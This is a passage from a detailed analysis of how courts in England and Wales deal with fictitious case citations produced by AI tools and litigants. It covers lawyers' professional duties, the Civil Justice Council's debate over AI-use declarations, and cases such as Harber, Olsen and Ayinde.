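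On Thursday the barrister copies the case into a skeleton argument and files it. The barrister is personally responsible for the document. Trusting the solicitor's research is no defence to a charge of incompetence, but it may be a defence to a charge of recklessness if the barrister honestly assumed that the solicitor had checked it. The solicitor is in a worse position than on Tuesday, because paragraph 1.4 may apply now that the false case has reached the court. Neither can avoid responsibility by blaming the other. Both have probably been negligent, but neither is in contempt.

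Suppose the landlord's solicitor can't find the case and spends three hours searching for it, beyond the ordinary work of looking up an opponent's authorities, at £250 an hour. A junior barrister spends another two hours at £150 an hour. The landlord has wasted £1,050 and could ask the court to order the tenant's lawyers to pay it. The landlord could not recover the cost of defending the whole claim this way, because the invented case did not cause that cost.

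The following Monday the landlord's solicitor writes to say that the case does not exist. The barrister and the instructing solicitor can check this in a few minutes by searching the National Archives. Once the barrister knows the case does not exist, failing to correct the skeleton argument counts as knowingly misleading the court. The instructing solicitor can no longer leave the matter to the barrister either, because paragraph 1.4 covers omissions and allowing others to mislead.

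The lawyers' safest course is to tell the court and the landlord that day, withdraw the citation, explain how it got there and offer to pay for the wasted time. They also have duties to the tenant. The SRA's code requires solicitors to be honest and open with clients when things go wrong. Under the Bar Standards Board's guidance, a barrister who thinks the instructing solicitor has been negligent should make sure the client receives advice about it. The solicitor must also promptly report any facts that could amount to a serious breach of the regulator's rules, including facts about the solicitor's own conduct. A prompt correction might not prevent a referral, but it would count strongly in their favour.

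If they reply instead that there has been a "minor citation error", and the barrister relies on the case at the hearing, the barrister has knowingly broken rules rC3 and rC6, which could be a contempt. The solicitor who helped write the reply could be complicit, and each further letter would add to the landlord's wasted costs.

The consequences also change if one of them knew from the beginning that the case was invented. A solicitor who knew this on Tuesday, and sent the case so that the barrister would use it, could be in contempt without ever addressing the court. The earlier case of the imprisoned barrister suggests that the police might also become involved, depending on the solicitor's purpose. The unsuspecting barrister could still face a wasted costs order and a referral for failing to check. If only the barrister knew, the barrister would risk contempt, and the solicitor would answer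 for passing on unchecked research.

### AI guidance, and what is binding in it

Regulators and professional bodies had also issued guidance specifically about AI before *Ayinde*. The High Court reviewed this guidance in June 2025 and found that there was plenty of it. The texts it described are now at least eighteen months old, so a lawyer today would need to look for later versions.

In its January 2024 guidance, the Bar Council told barristers not to take the output of language models on trust and to keep proper procedures for checking it. It warned that misleading the court with such output, even unintentionally, would count as incompetent and grossly negligent and might lead to disciplinary proceedings. Barristers could also face claims for professional negligence, defamation or breaches of data protection law.

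The Bar Standards Board had published a blog post in October 2023 about *Mata v Avianca*, a New York case in which lawyers filed fictitious citations from ChatGPT. The post reminded barristers that they remain answerable for their research and arguments. A November 2023 SRA report on AI risks explained hallucination to solicitors and warned that the results can be highly plausible. The court also cited the guidance for judges, which it considered just as relevant to lawyers. That guidance warns against entering private information into public AI tools and calls them a poor way to find new information that the user cannot verify.

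These documents do not all have the same force. Under the Bar Standards Board's Handbook, in the version in force from 15 June 2026, barristers must have regard to the Board's relevant guidance. Departing from guidance, such as that on checking research, does not in itself prove a breach, but the barrister must then show how they met the underlying obligation in another way. It is less clear whether a blog post counts as guidance.

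The Bar Council and the Law Society represent their professions but do not discipline them, so their guidance is not part of a professional code. But if the Bar Council has told every barrister to verify AI output, a barrister who did not will find it hard to argue that ordinary competent barristers would also have failed to check. The SRA's risk report is not part of the solicitors' code either, but it makes ignorance of hallucinations a poor excuse for a solicitor.

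The High Court concluded that publishing guidance was not enough on its own, and asked the Bar Council, the Law Society and the Council of the Inns of Court to consider urgently what else to do. According to Local Government Lawyer, the final report still left guidance on AI mainly to the regulators, and joint guidance was only a possibility for them to explore. At present, a solicitor and a barrister who prepare the same skeleton argument answer to different regulators, whose rules define misleading the court differently.

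## Why the Council rejected a declaration, and the objections

The working group preferred to rely on these duties, rather than an AI declaration, to safeguard written advocacy, even though separate regulators enforce them. It gave most of its reasons in February 2026 in a few short paragraphs of the Civil Justice Council's interim report, nearly all in the chapter on statements of case. In the next chapter, it applied the same reasons to skeleton arguments. The group was consulting on initial views, and several of its reasons are predictions of what a declaration "might" do.

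### A named lawyer already answers for the document

The group rejected a declaration mainly because a regulated lawyer already takes responsibility for written advocacy. It noted that New South Wales and some American courts seemed to require a statement about AI in statements of case, but it was "not convinced" that England and Wales needed one if it was clear who was professionally responsible. The group acknowledged that skeleton arguments are a harder case because they have no statement of truth, but it still thought that clarity about responsibility was what mattered.

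The argument depends on how far judges can trust lawyers. The interim report quotes the High Court's remark in *Ayinde* that the court must be able to "rely without question on the integrity of those who appear before it". If a judge can rely on the barrister, it makes little difference whether the first draft came from a pupil, an old document or a chatbot. The Bar Council made the same point in its April 2026 response to the consultation.

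A lawyer's name on a document identifies who will have to explain a mistake, but it doesn't show that the lawyer looked for mistakes before filing. An AI declaration has much the same weakness, since it discloses a possible source of error without showing whether anyone corrected the errors. The group's reasoning therefore works quite well against a declaration of AI use, but it is less convincing against a verification statement, in which the lawyer would tell the judge that they had checked the citations.

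The October 2025 guidance for judges, quoted in the interim report, is also based on the lawyer's responsibility, so a lawyer who uses AI responsibly does not normally need to mention it. But lawyers decide for themselves whether their use was responsible, so a judge cannot tell from a barrister's silence about AI whether the barrister checked every case or none.

The guidance partly deals with this by letting judges ask lawyers about checks, but it presents this as a temporary measure that may be necessary "until the legal profession becomes familiar with these new technologies". If a document from a litigant in person looks as though a chatbot helped to write it, the judge may also ask whether one did. English judges can already get something like a declaration by asking for it, but they first need a reason to ask.

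### Which uses would count

The working group also doubted that lawyers could say reliably when they had used AI. It thought that AI was becoming so integrated into legal tools that it might soon be difficult to tell when a lawyer had used it, and how. Any declaration would also have to specify which uses counted. The Civil Justice Council's interim report lists three candidates:

- generating text that sets out evidence or asserts facts
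- administrative uses, such as correcting spelling or transcribing speech
- using legal research software to find legislation and cases, to generate legal argument, or both.

The Bar Council particularly objected to declaring AI-assisted research. It saw "no principled basis" for making barristers disclose such research when they do not have to disclose using Westlaw or Practical Law, two established legal research services that increasingly include AI. Lawyers' concern about precision extended beyond opponents of new rules. An expert quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Consultation opens over AI use in English litigation* expected the consultation to help produce sensible guardrails, but said they would need to be precise.

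AI is difficult to define, though perhaps not as difficult as these arguments imply. The working group itself suggested that "artificial intelligence" might be clear enough for court rules. In its answer on skeleton arguments, the Bar Council complained that there was no clear and workable definition. Later in the same response, it quoted the definition used by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, which covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or recommendations. Read literally, this definition could include a spelling checker, but the Bar Council concluded that the term was clear enough for the consultation's purposes, mainly because the questions concerned generative AI.

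The declarations the Council recommends for witnesses and experts also require someone to decide which uses of AI count. Both depend on whether AI "generated or influenced" the substance of a document, and lawyers have already told Law360 that they aren't sure what "influenced" covers. If that imprecision is acceptable for witnesses, imprecision isn't a sufficient reason on its own to reject a declaration for lawyers.

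However, a witness should normally be able to say that AI did not affect the substance of the statement, so that declaration discourages a use of AI that the court wants to prevent. Lawyers are allowed to use AI to draft arguments, so a declaration would change only what they report, and they could easily report it wrongly. For example, a solicitor might tell the court that nobody had used AI on a skeleton argument, then discover that the firm's research database had added an AI ranking system the previous month. The declaration would be untrue even if the skeleton argument was entirely accurate.

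Research is the most difficult category, and the one that divided the working group. If a declaration left research out, a barrister could cite a case invented by a chatbot and have nothing to declare, as long as they wrote the argument without AI. A declaration covering all AI research could soon apply to almost every skeleton argument that cites a case.

The Bar Council suggested a better distinction, between tools that only retrieve authorities and tools that can also generate them. But it would not vouch for AI research products. Its guidance refers to a study that cast doubt on their reliability, and the Bar Council said that individual barristers and chambers were still testing them and had reached no consensus. Some products both retrieve and generate, so a lawyer couldn't always tell from a product's name which kind it was.

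### One skeleton argument and three tools

Suppose a barrister acts for a restaurant that is suing a supplier for delivering its ovens late. The barrister writes a 30-paragraph skeleton argument using three kinds of software. A spelling checker corrects typing errors throughout. An AI research tool searches a collection of judgments and suggests eight cases. The barrister reads five of them and cites them in paragraphs 6 to 15. A drafting assistant turns the barrister's notes on lost profits into paragraphs 18 to 24. It also adds a sixth case, which does not exist, and the barrister does not notice.

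What the barrister has to tell the court depends on the question in the rule.

| Question in the rule | What the barrister would have to write | What the judge would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Did you use AI at all? | "I used AI to prepare this document." | Very little, because the spelling checker alone might require the same sentence |
| Did you use AI for anything except administrative work and research? | "I used AI to draft part of this document." | That AI produced some of the text, but not which part |
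| Which tools did you use, and where? | "A research tool found the cases in paragraphs 6 to 15. A drafting assistant wrote the first version of paragraphs 18 to 24." | Where to look first, but not whether the barrister has checked anything |
| Have you checked your authorities? | "I have confirmed that all six cases exist and support the points for which I cite them." | That a named lawyer vouches for the citations, wherever they came from |

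A declaration that lists the AI tools used and the paragraphs they were used for is by far the most useful kind. A judge with ten minutes could look up the cases cited in paragraphs 18 to 24 and find the problem. But the barrister would have to keep a record while drafting, and edits would soon make it out of date. If the barrister completely rewrites paragraph 20 and moves half of paragraph 22 into paragraph 9, it isn't clear what the declaration should say about those paragraphs.

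A declaration could also lead the judge to check the wrong paragraphs. Suppose the restaurant's solicitor had found the invented case with a chatbot and emailed it to the barrister without mentioning AI, and the barrister had typed it into paragraph 27. An honest declaration about the barrister's own tools would then make paragraph 27 look safer than paragraphs 18 to 24.

The verification statement avoids both problems, because the barrister has to look up all six cases, whoever supplied them. The barrister can't find the sixth and removes it before the judge sees it. A careless barrister might sign without checking, but falsely stating that the checks were done is much harder to excuse as an honest mistake than overlooking a bad citation.

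The Bar Council's fallback position was close to this. If the Civil Justice Council insisted on a declaration for skeleton arguments, the Bar Council thought one based on the New South Wales rule might be appropriate. To the extent that barristers had used AI, they would state that they had checked that the references existed and were accurate and relevant. Barristers would still need to know whether anyone had used AI. Requiring the statement whether or not AI was used would be simpler, and would also cover citations miscopied without AI. For statements of case, the Bar Council's fallback was a declaration limited to AI-generated text that sets out evidence or asserts facts.

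### Delay and the name of the tool

The working group feared that a statement that did more than acknowledge responsibility might lead to more questions for the court and add to delays. In the restaurant's case, the supplier's lawyers might ask which drafting assistant the barrister had used, what instructions it had received and whether anyone had uploaded confidential documents. A judge might then have to decide whether the barrister must answer, even though the answers would not help establish when the ovens arrived.

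There are some grounds for this fear. On disclosure, the Civil Justice Council's interim report anticipates arguments about whether parties must reveal the prompts they gave an AI tool and the sample documents they used to test those prompts. The Bar Council similarly warned that if experts had to declare their use of AI, opponents might mount tactical challenges over minor undeclared uses, such as using it as a dictionary or thesaurus.

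The group did not support its prediction with evidence of actual delay. It knew that some courts abroad already required declarations, and their experience could have shown whether judges there faced many more disputes. It decided that a full review of international practice would not be the best use of its limited resources because countries had reached no consensus. This was understandable for a small group, but it left the argument about delay largely untested. A fair comparison would also include the time that courts lose when a fictitious citation gets through. The risk of delay would depend on the wording too, since a fixed sentence about checking citations gives an opponent less to argue about than an open-ended account of the software used.

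The group worried that naming an AI tool in any of the declarations it was considering, including those for evidence, might seem to shift responsibility away from the lawyer. It also saw a possible benefit, because the court could confirm that the person had used "a recognised and trusted AI model".

The Bar Council gave more weight to the benefit. It argued that nobody could accurately assess AI's effect on a document's reliability without knowing which tool was used. It therefore wanted any required endorsement to name the tool, with a possible exception for skeleton arguments that carried a New South Wales-style statement. That exception makes sense because a judge can look up a case faster than they can find out how reliable a product is, and even a well-known product can give a wrong answer.

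The concern about shifting responsibility is the weakest of the reasons given in February as an objection to declarations in general. A declaration doesn't have to name a tool, and one that does can also say that the lawyer takes full responsibility for the contents.

### The principle in the final report

The group's focus on "the result" of using AI, which Legal Futures reported in connection with witnesses, justifies the decision on written advocacy better than some of the February reasons do. When a lawyer uses AI for a skeleton argument, the judge and the opponent can assess the result by following the reasoning, challenging it and looking up the cases, without knowing how the lawyer produced it. With a witness statement, they can't compare the finished account with what the witness would have said without AI.

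In February, the group had already distinguished evidence of fact from the product of legal research, and the Bar Council agreed that the difference justified separate treatment. When the final report came out, Sir Geoffrey Vos said in a comment published by Local Government Lawyer that the policy maintained professional responsibility while adding "targeted safeguards where they are needed".

The principle has limits. A judge with a long list of hearings may not have time to look up every case. The interim report warns that language models reflect errors and biases in their training data, which may be harder to identify than hallucinations. A drafting assistant might, for example, cite only genuine cases but present one side of a disputed legal question as settled because most of its training data favoured that side. A verification statement would not reveal this problem, and a bare declaration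 of AI use would give the judge only a vague reason to be suspicious.

### What the consultation found

The consultation asked anyone who preferred a declaration for written advocacy to explain why and to consider which uses of AI it should cover. The working group had found those uses difficult to define.

The published accounts do not give the number of responses. In his foreword to the final report, quoted by Carolino, Sir Colin Birss wrote that the group had received "many responses" and had considered all of them carefully.

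By the July update, the group considered existing professional duties sufficient for lawyers' drafting. According to Local Government Lawyer, the group supported keeping the current position "subject to finalisation", so the decision was not yet formal.

Weightmans' *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents* (2026) describes a "strong consensus" against additional AI rules for lawyers' documents. The article, written for insurers by a law firm that had responded to the consultation, welcomes the result because many insurers' claims teams and law firms already use AI. Such a consensus is good evidence that lawyers find the existing arrangements workable, but weaker evidence that those arrangements protect the courts, because lawyers would have had to do the extra work a declaration required.

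The Bar Council was among those who agreed with the proposal. It argued that further requirements could duplicate existing obligations and add complexity "without materially enhancing the protection" of the court or the other parties. But it also said that courts could not necessarily be confident that even legal practitioners understood AI well, so at least some rules, practice directions or guidance were necessary. It understood that the Bar Standards Board aimed to introduce specific rules on barristers' use of AI.

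The Law Society was more willing to accept disclosure. As Carey reported in *Law Society supports disclosure obligations for AI use in court documents*, it called for "new, straightforward and pragmatic obligations" either to disclose AI use or to declare that there was none. These would apply "in prescribed circumstances", so it is unclear whether the Society wanted them for skeleton arguments. It preferred phasing in rules to amending the Civil Procedure Rules immediately. First it wanted urgent guidance from the SRA and HM Courts and Tribunals Service, and it supported interim measures to give lawyers some certainty.

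The Society also asked the Ministry of Justice to review the use of AI across the justice system, not just in court documents, saying that the "stakes are high when AI is used in court", according to Today's Family Lawyer's *Law Society calls for public consultation on use of AI in courts*. The Council's decision not to require declarations in written advocacy does not plainly contradict the Society's position, but the Society was clearly more sympathetic to disclosure than the Bar Council was.

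In *ACL: All court documents should include declaration on use of AI* (2026), the Association of Costs Lawyers, whose members specialise in disputes about legal fees, argued that a declaration requirement should cover every court document, whoever wrote it. Under its proposal, regulators would set standards for the use of AI, and procedural rules would ensure the court knew about that use. A declaration would be needed only when AI had generated or materially altered substantive content, so lawyers would not have to mention spelling or formatting software.

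The Association drew its argument from its members' own field. A party that wins a case may send the loser a bill of costs, listing the legal work it wants the loser to pay for. The Association said that there were "numerous cases" in which solicitors had signed bills that were prepared by unregulated costs specialists and later proved inaccurate. The opponent and the court usually can't investigate what the signature certifies. This directly challenges the idea that a responsible lawyer's name on a document is enough, although it concerns bills rather than skeleton arguments. But the solicitors who signed inaccurate bills might also have signed an inaccurate AI declaration. The Association partly answered this by suggesting an added confirmation that the signatory had checked any AI-generated output.

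The Association also made the opposite prediction to the working group about delay. It thought a declaration should guard against "satellite litigation", meaning side disputes, arising from incorrect or excessively long legal arguments. Neither side offered figures. Declarations could reduce delay if they make lawyers check their work, or add to it if opponents start arguing about the declarations themselves.

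### Would a declaration alert the judge?

The interim report by the Civil Justice Council's working group says that a declaration by litigants in person might "at least alert the court" to possible inaccurate or fictitious material, although litigants could ignore the requirement. The report reaches no settled view on the idea. The same warning could help a judge who reads an invented case in a barrister's skeleton argument, and who might be less suspicious of a barrister than of a litigant in person.

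The group would presumably answer that judges can rely on a lawyer's professional duties but not on a litigant's knowledge of the law. That justifies treating the two differently when lawyers observe their duties, but it is a weaker justification when they don't, which is when a warning would matter.

More seriously, the warning becomes less useful as more lawyers use AI. In a hypothetical set of 100 skeleton arguments, two contain fictitious citations from AI. If only ten lawyers used AI and all ten declare it, a judge can concentrate on those ten documents, one in five of which contains fictitious citations. If 80 used AI and declare it, the rate among declared documents is one in 40, hardly more than the one in 50 among all 100.

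The warning can even mislead if careless lawyers are also careless about declaring. Suppose that 80 lawyers have used AI, but one of the two with fictitious citations fails to say so. One in 79 declared documents then contains fictitious citations, compared with one in 21 of the others. A judge who checked only the declared documents would be checking the safer group. These figures are invented, but they show why a declaration that works well while AI is rare might be nearly useless once most lawyers use it.

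### Would it make lawyers check?

A declaration might help the lawyer more than the judge. A barrister who has to sign a statement about AI use just before filing may remember that an AI tool added a case to the draft, and go back to look it up, even if no judge or opponent ever reads the statement.

The Bar Council replied that such a statement would only repeat what practitioners must already do. That is true but not decisive, because English procedure often asks people to confirm in writing that they have met an existing obligation. One example is the lawyer's certificate under Practice Direction 57AC. According to the interim report, the Business and Property Courts have welcomed that direction, at least anecdotally. The Civil Justice Council also decided that a new declaration for witnesses was worthwhile, although witnesses already had to sign a statement of truth.

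A bigger obstacle is that declarations could become routine. The Bar Council said that some expert reports already included a standard sentence stating that the expert had used AI to prepare the document. A firm could add a similar sentence to its template for skeleton arguments, and after a few weeks nobody would think about it. The Bar Council also pointed out that declaring the use of AI does not show that an expert used it consistently with their duties. The same applies to lawyers.

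A verification statement could also become routine, but it would at least require lawyers to confirm that they had done the checking that prevents the harm. A barrister who used no AI and trusted a solicitor's research could truthfully complete an AI declaration, which covers only the software used, without reading any of the cited judgments.

### Would it help the other side?

Without a declaration, the opponent has to discover an invented case without help. This is easy for a large firm with subscriptions to several databases, whose lawyers would normally read the other side's cases anyway. It is harder for a litigant in person who has only free websites with incomplete collections. With a detailed declaration, that litigant could see which paragraphs to check first.

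This is a good argument for giving opponents more help, but a declaration would do so only indirectly. The party that cites a case is usually best placed to produce it. For many hearings, the parties already prepare a bundle of the authorities they rely on, and a lawyer who can't find a judgment can't include a genuine copy. Requiring a copy of each authority, or a working link to it, with every skeleton argument would let the opponent read the cited cases, whether or not AI was involved.

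All the members who responded to the Association of Costs Lawyers' survey worried about the confidentiality of legal papers entered into AI tools, which affects clients as well as opponents. The Association wanted the declaration to bind every signatory to the same data protection obligation. A lawyer who read that wording in advance might avoid a public chatbot. But lawyers would sign the declaration after drafting, when confidential papers might already have left the firm, so training and rules about approved software would probably protect those papers better.

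### Do professional duties work too late?

Lawyers must check their citations before filing, but judges and regulators usually learn of a failure to check only afterwards. By then the court may have postponed a hearing, and a wasted costs order can't restore the lost time. A supporter of declarations could reasonably argue that the Council should have chosen a system that prevents errors instead of one that assigns blame for them.

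The Council's defenders could answer that penalties also affect how lawyers behave beforehand. A barrister who knows that a fictitious citation may lead to a referral has a strong reason to look up every case. The court would have to enforce a declaration in much the same way, because it would usually discover a false one only after something had gone wrong.

Deterrence works best on people who know they are taking a risk. It works much less well on lawyers who believe a research tool can't invent cases, or who assume a colleague has already checked them. The Bar Council's doubts about practitioners' understanding of AI suggest there may be many such lawyers. They need a reminder when they file, and the most useful one would be a question about whether they had found and read each case they cited.

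## Harber and other cases without lawyers

Lawyers learn how to look up cases, but Felicity Harber, a taxpayer who represented herself before the First-tier Tribunal in 2023, did not know that free websites of judgments existed. The tribunal hears appeals against decisions by public bodies, including the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC). Its decision in *Harber v HMRC* [2023] UKFTT 1007 (TC) is one of the earliest in the United Kingdom to deal with fictitious citations generated by AI.

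### Nine decisions in the taxpayer's favour

Harber had disposed of a property without telling HMRC that she owed capital gains tax on the profit. HMRC charged her a penalty of £3,265.11. A taxpayer with a "reasonable excuse" does not have to pay such a penalty, and Harber gave her mental health and her ignorance of the law as excuses. In a written response, she listed nine earlier tribunal decisions in which taxpayers had succeeded with a reasonable excuse, giving a name, a date and a short summary for each.

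Neither HMRC's representative nor the tribunal could find the nine decisions. Harber said that a friend in a solicitor's office had supplied them. She had no copies of the full texts. When the tribunal asked whether the decisions might have come from an AI system such as ChatGPT, she said it was possible but she could not see why it mattered, because there must be other cases in which the tribunal had accepted excuses like hers.

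She also asked how the tribunal could be confident that HMRC's own cases were genuine. HMRC had provided each judgment in full, and anyone could find the same judgments on public websites.

The failed searches showed that the decisions didn't exist, but not where they came from. The tribunal concluded that AI had generated them, partly because Harber had no other explanation. It also noticed that all but one concerned penalties for filing a return late, which was not what Harber had done. Six of the nine summaries used the American spelling "favor", and identical phrases recurred. Judges can no longer rely on such clues, since a current chatbot will usually write British English when asked about a British tax appeal, but they can still search for the case to check that it exists.

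The tribunal accepted that Harber had not known the cases were false or how to check them. It ignored the cases, applied the established law on reasonable excuses, dismissed her appeal and upheld the penalty. It imposed no separate penalty for the citations.

The tribunal thought invented cases would probably affect the result less in an appeal like Harber's than in many other kinds of litigation, because the law was settled and the outcome depended on her circumstances. But the invented cases had still wasted public money and the time of HMRC and the tribunal, which left less of both for other people waiting for their appeals. The tribunal also agreed with the American judge in *Mata v Avianca* that fake judgments encourage cynicism about the legal system.

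### A couple who were right about the law

Birgitte and Karsten Olsen, a married couple with backgrounds in engineering and business, had much more money at stake. In 2013 a Danish court ordered them to pay just over €5.8 million, plus about 1.25 million kroner, because they had guaranteed loans to their failed renewable energy business. The creditor registered the judgment in England on 16 August 2023, a few hours before the ten-year Danish time limit ran out. The Olsens appealed to the High Court without a lawyer, and Mr Justice Kerr's judgment in *Birgitte Wagner Olsen & Anor v Finansiel Stabilitet A/S* (2025) describes what they submitted.

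The Olsens' bundle of authorities contained a two-page summary of a Court of Appeal case called "Flynn v Breitenbach" ([2020] EWCA Civ 1336). According to the summary, an English court could not enforce a foreign judgment after the time limit in its home country had expired. The Olsens had not cited the case in their 30-page skeleton argument, but they showed it to the judge during the hearing. Nobody could find the case in the Court of Appeal's records or on BAILII, a free website of judgments.

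The Olsens said a German lawyer, whom they did not name, had given them the summary. After making phone calls over lunch, they still insisted the case was real. Overnight they wrote that it came from a network of law firms and banks, which had assured them it was in "internal databases". They backed down on the second morning, and Karsten Olsen told the judge they had been "poorly advised".

Kerr made no finding that AI had written the summary. Its style suggested to him that the writer was a lawyer who knew the relevant European regulation but whose first language was not English. He also found it difficult to accept that the writer had not known the case was false. *Olsen* is therefore a case about fictitious citations, but it isn't proof of what chatbots do. A rule that covered only AI use might never have applied to it.

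Kerr agreed with the Olsens on the point of law, so they had not needed the invented case. He upheld the registration but declared that its effect had expired at midnight on the day it was made, which left it worthless to the creditor. He relied partly on a genuine case, *Coursier*, which supported the Olsens' best argument. The creditor's own solicitor had properly drawn it to the court's attention in evidence when applying for registration.

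In his second judgment, *Birgitte Wagner Olsen & Anor v Finansiel Stabilitet A/S (Consequential Matters)* (2025), Kerr treated the couple as the successful side, who would normally expect to recover costs, but awarded them nothing for the appeal because of their long and repetitive documents and the invented case. He assumed in their favour that they had not known the case was false, but still called the episode "bad misconduct", because even inadvertently misleading a court "strikes at the heart of the judicial process". They also remained liable for £12,500 of the creditor's costs from the original registration.

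### Tax appeals since Harber

Tribunals have continued to receive such material from people without lawyers. In *Gary Elden v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2026), HMRC asked the tribunal to strike out the appeal of a taxpayer who represented himself. It relied on a rule that lets the tribunal end a case when a party's failure to co-operate makes it impossible to deal with the case fairly and justly. The decision's summary describes its subject as a lack of co-operation with the tribunal and "inaccurate use of AI". Judge Allatt refused the application on 8 January 2026, so Elden kept his right to have the appeal heard.

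Rafique, a former restaurateur, was appealing against personal liability for his company's VAT. City AM's *Tax judge criticises 'fabricated AI cases' cited in appeal against HMRC* reports that the tribunal found AI had generated several of his important communications and skeleton arguments, and that he had sent them without checking them. Some of the cases he cited did not exist, and others were real but did not support his points. The judge expressed sympathy for litigants in person who think AI could help. Rafique lost the appeal, though not as a penalty for his citations, and he did not face contempt proceedings.

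None of these tax cases would fall under the practice direction that the Civil Justice Council wants, because the First-tier Tribunal follows its own rules, not the Civil Procedure Rules. *Harber* is still useful evidence about the civil courts, because people without lawyers bring cases there too and can use the same chatbots.

### What a judge can do without a regulator

The Council's argument for trusting lawyers does not apply to any of these litigants. In its February interim report, the Civil Justice Council's working group wrote that unrepresented litigants "must not knowingly mislead the court". That duty is much narrower than a lawyer's. It forbids Harber from citing a case she knows is invented, but it doesn't require the competence she would have needed to find that out. A solicitor who had unknowingly filed the same nine fake decisions would probably have breached the duty to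 check AI research that the High Court described in *Ayinde*.

A court also cannot use two of the seven powers listed in *Ayinde* against litigants in person. It cannot refer them to a regulator, because they have none, or make a wasted costs order, which applies only to lawyers and others who represent a party. It can still use the other five powers, which range from public criticism to referral to the police.

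*Olsen* shows how hard it is to use the more serious of these. Kerr said he had "narrowly and somewhat reluctantly" decided against a summons for contempt. He did not think a judge could be sure, to the criminal standard, that the couple knew the summary was a fake, and nobody could compel them to name the person who had supplied it. He also considered that they were 67 and 63, unemployed and living on universal credit, a state benefit, and that Karsten Olsen had suffered from long covid. They had gained no advantage from the summary, and contempt proceedings would have entitled them to legal aid, which would have cost the public much more than the proceedings were likely to recover.

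Costs orders are easier to make because they don't depend on dishonesty. But the Olsens lost money only because they had won and had costs to claim. An order to pay the other side's costs may have little effect on someone who has no money, and in most tax appeals each side pays its own costs anyway.

In *Harber* and *Olsen*, the other side had a professional representative. HMRC's representative searched for Harber's cases, and the creditor's barrister could tell Kerr that "Flynn v Breitenbach" stood out from the other authorities in the bundle. When neither side has a lawyer, the judge may be the only person at the hearing who knows how to look up a case.

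These cases don't undermine the Council's decision about lawyers, who have duties that Harber and the Olsens did not have, but they do show a limit to what it can achieve. Even if every solicitor and barrister in England and Wales checked every citation, people representing themselves would still submit invented cases to the courts.

### Should litigants in person declare AI use?

The interim report's argument for having litigants in person declare AI use was that a declaration might warn the judge. The warning would be more useful than one from a lawyer, because many litigants in person don't know about the risk of using AI and don't intend to mislead anyone. They rarely have the skills to verify what a chatbot gives them, according to the guidance for judges quoted in the same report.

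However, the working group did not want to discourage people from using AI when they have no other help, and it thought some might ignore the requirement. It also pointed out that litigants in person were presenting incorrect law to judges long before chatbots existed, and that even the most conscientious can get the law wrong.

*Harber* and *Olsen* suggest another objection, which the interim report does not discuss. Harber said that her cases came from a friend, and the Olsens said that theirs came from lawyers. If this was true, all three could have honestly declared that they had not used AI, and the judge would have had no warning and might even have been reassured. Rafique is the better example for supporters of a declaration, because the tribunal found that AI had produced his skeleton arguments, and the judge would have known where to start checking if he had honestly declared it.

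Requiring litigants to supply each judgment, or a link to it, might do more, especially if the form explained where to find judgments for free. Harber would then have learned about the public websites before the hearing instead of during it. She had only summaries of her nine decisions, and the Olsens had only a summary of theirs, so neither could have complied. Because the free websites are incomplete, the form would also need to let litigants say they could not find the full text.

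Under their guidance, judges who suspect that a litigant has used a chatbot should ask what checks the litigant has made and explain who is responsible for the document. In Harber, that conversation happened too late to save HMRC's time.

Witnesses of fact, not their lawyers, would make the recommended declaration, so it could also affect litigants in person, who often give evidence in their own cases. Unless the rule committee provides an exception, a litigant who has used a chatbot to turn rough notes into a witness statement may be unable to sign the declaration, and may have no solicitor to explain why.

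### Guidance, and a limit of five pages

Legal Futures reported that respondents to the consultation asked for guidance on litigants in person, even though the working group's terms of reference excluded such litigants. According to Local Government Lawyer, the group recognised the "distinct and evolving challenges" they posed in its July update. In October the group called for urgent work by the Council and the rule committee, but it recommended only that they consider guidance. It did not propose what the guidance should contain or recommend a declaration.

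Guidance suits people like Harber, who would presumably have checked her cases if she had known how. It would do little to stop someone who knows a citation is doubtful and files it anyway. It also has to reach people before they file, and people without lawyers have no professional body to send it to them. A page on a court website does little for someone who asks a chatbot instead of visiting it.

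In a speech to legal regulators shortly before the final report, Sir Colin Birss suggested a simpler approach, in which litigants in person would have perhaps five pages to explain their case and could attach as many exhibits as they liked (Rose, 2026, *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case*). He pointed out that the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeal have page limits, while lower courts often have none. A few weeks earlier, Legal Futures had reported on a litigant in person who filed a 300-page skeleton argument.

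Birss said that a real lawyer would be far better than a chatbot, but that many of the people using chatbots "would never see a real lawyer". Judges often found that AI helped litigants without lawyers explain themselves more clearly and make more relevant points. Birss also warned that AI might mask problems with a litigant's mental capacity.

In November 2026 a High Court judge allowed successful litigants in person to recover the £1,488 they had paid for a subscription to an AI legal research tool (Rose, 2026, *Court allows successful LiPs to recover cost of AI legal research tool*). The general benefit of such tools to litigants is harder to judge. A review covered in *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (Jones, 2026) found that people were measuring AI in the justice system by its efficiency rather than by whether it helped anyone deal with a legal problem. Birss's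 impression is informed, but nobody yet has a figure for the benefit to weigh against the time courts lose to invented cases.

The page limit has a good chance of becoming a rule. Birss said of the idea, "I propose to do it", and he was due to become Master of the Rolls on 1 November, an office whose previous holder sat on the rule committee. A limit would give judges much less to read and more time to check citations. It would not stop invented citations, since nine invented decisions with short summaries fit easily into five pages. The limit might not have covered "Flynn v Breitenbach", because it was in the bundle of authorities and not in the Olsens' written argument.

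## Ayinde and Al-Haroun: the High Court's judgment of June 2025

In February 2025 a solicitor for the London Borough of Haringey, a local authority, cited *Olsen* in a letter to the lawyers on the other side of a housing case. He had searched for five of the judgments they relied on and found none. Unlike the Olsens, those lawyers had professional duties to the court. Their response to his letters led to the judgment that the Civil Justice Council's working group quoted at the start of its interim report.

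The case produced two High Court decisions. In April 2025, Mr Justice Ritchie decided in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) who should pay for the work wasted on the citations. In June, Dame Victoria Sharp and Mr Justice Johnson considered in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) what should happen to the lawyers. They also dealt with a solicitor in an £89.4 million banking dispute.

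### The housing claim

Frederick Ayinde had chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure, and in May 2023 he had to leave his home of five years. His GP warned Haringey that he was at high risk of a stroke or heart attack and that homelessness multiplied the risk he faced by ten. Haringey decided that he had no priority need for housing. He slept on park benches and, in July 2024, had a heart attack.

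On 1 August 2024 a County Court judge quashed Haringey's decision. Haringey still did not house him or reply properly to his lawyers. On 19 August Haringey Law Centre, the charity representing him, therefore applied for judicial review, in which the High Court examines whether a public body has acted lawfully. The law centre had instructed Sarah Forey, who wrote and signed the grounds of the claim. She was a pupil barrister, still in the practical training that follows formal qualification.

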